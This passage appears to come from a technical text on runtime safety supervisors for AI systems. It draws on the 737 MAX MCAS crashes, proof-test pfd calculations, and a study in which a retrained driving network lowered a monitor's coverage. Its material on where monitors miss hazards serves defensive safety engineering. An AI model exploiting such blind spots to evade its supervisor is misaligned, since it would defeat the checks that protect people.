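The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was already high. Boeing therefore added MCAS, software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS worked much like a supervisor because it compared a sensor reading with a threshold and moved the controls without a pilot's command, although it contained no AI and human pilots flew the aircraft.

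A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor was enough to activate MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX function that automatically moves the stabiliser to push the nose down. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that on Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds. The pilots countered this with their trim switches, but five seconds later the stabiliser moved again. It did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. A similar false reading preceded the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which killed 157.

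The pilots were the backup if MCAS activated wrongly. Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the stabiliser movement. It tested this in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but did not simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement. On the accident flights, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to deal with several apparent problems at once.

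*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a Boeing test pilot who needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. On the Ethiopian flight, opposing MCAS became increasingly difficult and eventually impossible, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

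An alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed also failed silently. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it did not work on most of the fleet.

MCAS would have passed some of the simplicity checks described earlier, since it had few inputs and a short rule. The fault was in what Boeing required it to do. The FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, lists the changes that Boeing made before the aircraft returned to service:

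- MCAS uses both sensors, with safeguards against activation by a faulty one.
- It acts only once each time the sensors register a high angle.
- It stops moving the stabiliser while the pilots still have enough control to correct the aircraft's pitch.

The limits on how often and how far MCAS can act are probably the most useful of these for other supervisors, because they limit the harm even when the sensor data is wrong.

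### Proof tests for hidden hardware faults

Engineers look for silent hardware failures with proof tests, in which they periodically check that the protective function still works. Suppose dangerous failures that nothing else would reveal occur at a constant rate λ, and engineers test the supervisor every T hours. Just after a test, the chance that it has failed is zero. After t hours it is about λt, and just before the next test it is about λT. The average pfd is therefore about

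λT / 2

Lundteigen and Rausand's *Calculation of PFD using RBD* describes this average as the fraction of the test interval during which the function is unavailable. With a λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour and yearly tests, the average is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or about 4.4 × 10⁻³. The last column of the table adds a detector that misses one hazard in 1,000 even when all its hardware works.

| Test interval | Average pfd from hardware faults | Total with the detector's misses |
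|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 5.4 × 10⁻³ |
| One month | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| One week | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The total stays above 10⁻³ however often engineers test. A proof test helps with a broken relay because somebody then replaces it, which makes the supervisor as good as new. Replacement doesn't remove a design error or a model's blind spot, because every copy has it from the first day. If a detector misses people lying down at dusk and the monthly test includes no such image, the detector will keep passing and keep missing them. *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* therefore models software with a constant chance of failure on each demand, and treats the average pfd as mainly a hardware measure.

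According to *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, the formula also assumes that repairs take little time and applies only to functions that face no more than one demand a year. The formula suits a chemical plant's shutdown system better than a car's brakes. If a vehicle needs its emergency brakes every 100 hours, a hidden failure will usually cause an accident long before a yearly test could reveal it. The accident rate is then close to λ, and only much more frequent tests, such as a self-test before every trip, would reduce it.

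The test also has to find the fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg due to changes during the operational lifetime*, from an instrumentation company, separates the faults that a test can detect from those that stay hidden for the equipment's whole life. Suppose monthly tests find 90% of the faults in equipment that lasts ten years. The average pfd is

(0.9 × 10⁻⁶ × 730 / 2) + (0.1 × 10⁻⁶ × 87,600 / 2) ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻³

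This is slightly worse than a perfect test once a year. The Lion Air aircraft had such a hidden fault. According to the FAA, an earlier repair had left its replacement sensor miscalibrated, and the checks during that repair did not reveal the error. Before the fleet flew again, operators had to set each sensor to known positions and check its readings.

### Replacing the primary channel

A new driving AI doesn't affect the proof of an AI-agnostic supervisor as long as the proof's assumptions still hold. Engineers have to check them, because some may have depended on the old AI. For example, the braking car's trigger distance of 12.9 m assumes that the car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s². If nothing but the old AI's software enforced that limit and the new AI can accelerate at 3 m/s², the trigger distance has to increase to 13.3 m.

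A measured pfd is less secure, because a new AI can change how often and in what situations the supervisor has to act. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested how much this matters. They trained a neural network to drive in a simulated city and saved five versions of it. The monitor, which used no machine learning, had its own laser scanner and could trigger emergency braking.

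Each version drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor, each ending in a crash or arrival. The team then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented.

| Traffic | Measure | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| | Coverage | 76% | 57% |
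| | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| | Coverage | 75% | 60% |
| | Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

In the heavier traffic, version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The network had learned to avoid many of the hazards that the monitor handled well, so a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. Someone who assumed that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have underestimated version 5's crash rate with the monitor by 39%, on average across all the traffic conditions.

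These cars were far worse than any real product, and the simulation left out crashes caused by false braking. With the monitor, version 5 was also safer than version 1 in all the traffic conditions. Terrosi and colleagues claim only to have shown that the effect can occur, but that is enough to rule out the common shortcut of measuring the monitor's coverage once and multiplying it by each new AI's hazard rate. They recommend testing the AI and the monitor together after every change. This seems right wherever the safety claim relies on measured coverage, but excessive for a geofence whose proof covers every way of approaching the boundary.

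### Retraining the supervisor

Retraining a learned supervisor changes the component that the evidence was about. For the drone's downward camera, engineers would have to rerun the whole verification set, which takes little work. They would also have to replace any verification images they had used for retraining, which may take a lot of work.

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends storing the threats that a monitor detects, so that engineers can label them and use them to improve the system. But a model can lose old abilities as it learns new ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The stored threats also exclude any that the monitor missed, so training the primary channel on them may improve the AI mostly on hazards that the monitor already catches. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether this would reduce coverage further.

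| Evidence | After replacing the primary channel | After retraining the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a conventional rule and backup | Check the assumptions, then keep it | Keep it, if its assumptions about the learned part still hold |
| Formal proofs about the supervisor's network | Keep them | Redo them |
| Supervisor's measured pfd | Measure again in the situations that the new AI creates | Measure again with data that played no part in the retraining |
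| Rate of demands | Measure again | Check whether earlier or later interventions have changed it |
| False interventions | Measure again | Measure again |
| Joint failures of two AI channels | Measure again | Measure again |
| Isolation and handover time | Check again | Check again if the new model needs more computing |
| Hardware proof tests | Keep the schedule | Keep the schedule |

### Detecting drift

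Conditions can also change without an update, as sensors age, roads change or attackers find new methods. Safety performance indicators help engineers notice these changes. Bloomfield and Rushby describe them as runtime checks on the lesser claims that support a critical one. For example, the critical claim might be that a car won't hit pedestrians, and a supporting claim that it stays at least one metre away from them. A car that often comes closer may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does so, the design or the assurance case is probably wrong.

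For the braking car, the deceleration in each hard stop is a useful indicator. The distance rule assumes at least 5 m/s². A stop at 4.6 m/s² shows that the assumption was false on that road, even if there was no obstacle to hit.

Engineers also need to decide in advance how large a change should prompt an investigation. Suppose a fleet normally makes about 30 emergency stops a month. If the stops are independent and nothing has changed, fewer than one month in 1,000 should have 50 or more, so a month with 50 stops is strong evidence of a change.

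A fall in interventions is harder to interpret, because the AI may have improved or the supervisor may have started to miss hazards. Engineers can distinguish these by also recording near misses in which the supervisor did nothing. Suppose a fleet has 360 interventions and 40 near misses in one year, then 180 interventions and 60 near misses in the year after an update. Hazards have fallen from 400 to 240, but the supervisor now misses a quarter of them instead of a tenth. Engineers who logged only interventions might have concluded that the update was a complete success. The near misses have to come from a different source, such as another sensor or reports from people, because a supervisor can't log a hazard that it didn't detect.

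Somebody also has to act on the records. On the flight before the crash, a different crew flew the Lion Air aircraft with the same sensor fault, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including that nobody had fully documented the earlier crew's stall warning and emergency procedure in the aircraft's logs.

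*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (2024) notes that an alert may also require a change to the assurance case. If cars regularly brake at only 4.6 m/s² in autumn, engineers have to increase the trigger distance or restrict where the cars drive. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. This is a good reason to investigate near misses, but it doesn't justify deploying a supervisor whose initial risk is too high.

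### A monitor for the monitor

Adding another monitor can catch a supervisor's failures. Boeing added one to the 737 MAX after a review found a rare computer failure that pilots would have had to correct in time. According to the FAA, the new monitor detects and stops erroneous stabiliser commands from the flight control computers, so safety during such a failure no longer depends on how fast the pilots react.

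But each monitor can fail too, and can cause harm by intervening wrongly. Suppose a vehicle runs all year and needs its supervisor to act once a year. If the supervisor has the λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour given above and is tested yearly, hidden hardware faults cause one accident in about 230 years. Engineers then add a watchdog, a timer that stops the vehicle if the supervisor's regular signal doesn't arrive. Assume that the watchdog immediately catches 90% of the supervisor's hardware failures, that it wrongly stops the vehicle once in 10,000 hours, and that one in 10,000 of those stops causes a serious collision. The remaining hidden faults and the wrong stops together cause one accident in about 1,900 years, so the watchdog is well worth having.

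Adding a second watchdog to check the first would make the vehicle less safe if the first fails at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. At that rate, the first watchdog's failures lead to only about one accident in a million years, while the second's false stops would cause about one in 11,000 years.

The watchdog is useful because its task is much simpler than the supervisor's. It only checks that the supervisor is running, so it can't detect a wrong rule or a missed pedestrian. A watchdog would have found nothing wrong with MCAS, which was running normally on false data.

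Bloomfield and Rushby describe a hierarchy in which simpler or diverse systems check the guards that use AI, until the last guards are conventional ones that engineers can assure. The hierarchy can end at a component whose design people can examine completely, whose hardware they can test, and whose failure leads to a safe state. On the drone, Safeguard comes close to being such a component. For a pedestrian detector on an open road, a conventional monitor can check that the camera is sending new images, but not that the detector has found everyone in them. Another learned monitor might catch some of the misses, but the claim about pedestrians would still depend on test results.
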